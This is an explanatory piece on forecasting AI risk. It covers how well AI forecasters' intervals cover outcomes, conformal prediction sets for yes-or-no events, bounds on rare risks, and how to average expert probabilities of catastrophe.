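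None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance can't plausibly explain even the smallest of these shortfalls. When Qin and Andriushchenko didn't specify a coverage level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%, so asking for 90% helped.

To compare questions with very different units, they applied the Winkler score to logarithms. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and a result $y$ above it, the score is

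$$\log\frac{u}{l} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\log\frac{y}{u} .$$

A 90% interval from 10 to 40 scores 1.4 if it contains the result and 15.2 if the result is 80. An interval from 10 million to 40 million likewise scores 1.4 if the result is 20 million and 15.2 if it is 80 million. Sonnet 4.5 scored badly because its intervals were fairly wide and still missed 32% of the results.

With 1,000 resolved questions, conformal calibration could widen each system's intervals enough to give 90% coverage on further questions drawn from the same source. But widening every interval by the same factor would leave coverage uneven across questions. Most systems' intervals contained more than 80% of results between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a system made one round of searches to 65% when it made five, probably because it searched more on harder questions.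 The number of search rounds is known before the outcome, so a forecaster could use it to calibrate easy and hard questions separately. The size of the result isn't known in advance, so calibrating by size would have to rely on the size of the forecast.

AI systems have become better forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that the open problem is how far this extends to unusual ones.

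These comparisons concern accuracy, and an accurate forecaster can still give intervals that are too narrow. The most recent test of intervals, *CausalDS* (2026), used a different task, in which AI systems estimated causal effects from data and gave 95% intervals. Every system's coverage was below 95%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 46%. The two exams had only 7 and 34 usable intervals per run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but coverage was too low, as it was in QuantSightBench.

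### Conformal sets for yes-or-no events

Many questions about AI risk have no numerical answer. The event happens or it doesn't, and a conformal set for it can contain "yes", "no" or both. (It can also be empty, which is never useful.)

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its AI systems in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. A conformal method can score each of these forecasts by the probability given to the outcome that didn't happen, which produces scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.35. With only three past questions, the method can guarantee at most 75% coverage, using the largest score, 0.70, as the limit. The prediction set for the next question then contains every answer whose score would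 be no more than 0.70.

If the next forecast is 50%, both answers score 0.50 and the prediction set is "yes or no". If the forecast is 10%, "yes" scores 0.90 and drops out, which leaves "no". The calculation never produces a band such as "5 to 20%" around the 10% forecast. Such a band would have to contain the event's true probability, which nobody observes, even afterwards. OpenAI's higher rating for chemical and biological threats doesn't prove that the 30% forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% probability happen fairly often.

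For rare events, the coverage guarantee is also very easy to satisfy. If a kind of accident happens in one year out of 50, a forecaster who always answers "no" has 98% coverage overall and 0% in the years with an accident. A safety planner needs coverage in those years. The usual way to get it is to calibrate "yes" separately, using only the $n_1$ past cases in which the event happened. For a forecast probability $p$, "yes" then stays in the set as long as

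$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{past yes-cases with a score of at least } 1-p\}}{n_1+1} > \alpha .$$

For an event that has never occurred, $n_1$ is zero and the left-hand side is 1, so "yes" always stays in the set, whatever the expert thinks. Ruling out "yes" would take at least nine past occurrences at the 90% level and at least 99 at the 99% level, and no calibration set will ever contain that many global catastrophes.

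### Repeated and one-off risks

Some measures of risk are recorded repeatedly, such as the share of security tasks that an AI system completes and the number of AI incidents reported each quarter. The Cybench forecast above, which is an example of the first, was too low by 20 percentage points. A forecaster who predicts the number of reported incidents every quarter will have the nine errors needed for a 90% interval in a little over two years. Because the interval is for reported incidents, a new reporting law could make it miss even if the underlying risk didn't change. The interval also doesn't show how severe the worst incident will be.

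Probabilities for separate yes-or-no events can be checked across many forecasts. If forecasters give 10% to each of 1,000 events, about 100 of them should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events occurred. However, forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and a good average match over a million questions doesn't establish that any single 10% forecast is right.

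Checking the accuracy of small probabilities requires many comparable cases. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 0.5% from one of 1% takes more than 1,500 cases, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In January, Cotra gave a 0.5% probability to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI systems by the end of 2026. If the year ends without one, that result will be almost equally consistent with probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

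For one-off outcomes, an expert can still state a subjective probability, and readers can at least check it for consistency. Cotra estimated a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research in 2026 and considered this the main route to a loss of control. If it were the only route, the probability of losing control couldn't exceed 10%, and an overall probability of 0.5% would imply a 5% chance of losing control once automation had happened. Someone who thinks 5% is too low can dispute that number directly.

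An analyst can also calculate a bound from explicit assumptions. If $n$ independent trials with the same risk produce no failure, the 95% upper limit for that risk is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After 300 security tests without a breach, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 1% per test. After four years without an AI catastrophe, the limit is 53% per year, which is too high to be useful. Even that figure assumes the risk was the same every year, although AI systems have become far more capable.

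A third option is a range of scenarios with no stated coverage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare forecasts of advanced AI to military contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely they are. The paper recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and naming observable triggers for a change of plan, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own. The weakness of this approach is that planners can't give every scenario equal attention, so they still have to judge which are likely enough to matter.

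### Whether to average probabilities of catastrophe

There is a mathematical case for averaging. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $M$ experts' probabilities. Then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2 .$$

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the experts' average squared error. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of trends.

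A combined risk estimate depends heavily on the kind of average used. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.6%. Suppose also that a safeguard would remove the risk completely and that the catastrophe would cost 50 times as much as the safeguard. The safeguard is then worth buying if the risk is above 2%, which is true under the ordinary average but not under the log-odds average.

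If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%. That average suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right probability. Averaging on the log scale makes more sense if both experts are making rough, multiplicative errors about the same evidence. A forecaster could test which rule works better on resolved questions, but not on catastrophes that have never happened.

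The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Giving more weight to the best short-term forecasters would therefore have no clear effect on the average risk estimate, and there is no evidence yet that it would make the average more accurate.

Averaging also discards the reasons for the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The expert at 0.1% may think that AI research won't be automated soon, while the expert at 20% may expect it next year. They might agree about the danger once automation has happened, in which case a planner should watch for signs of automation. A published average of 10%, which neither expert believes, gives the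 planner no reason to watch for them.
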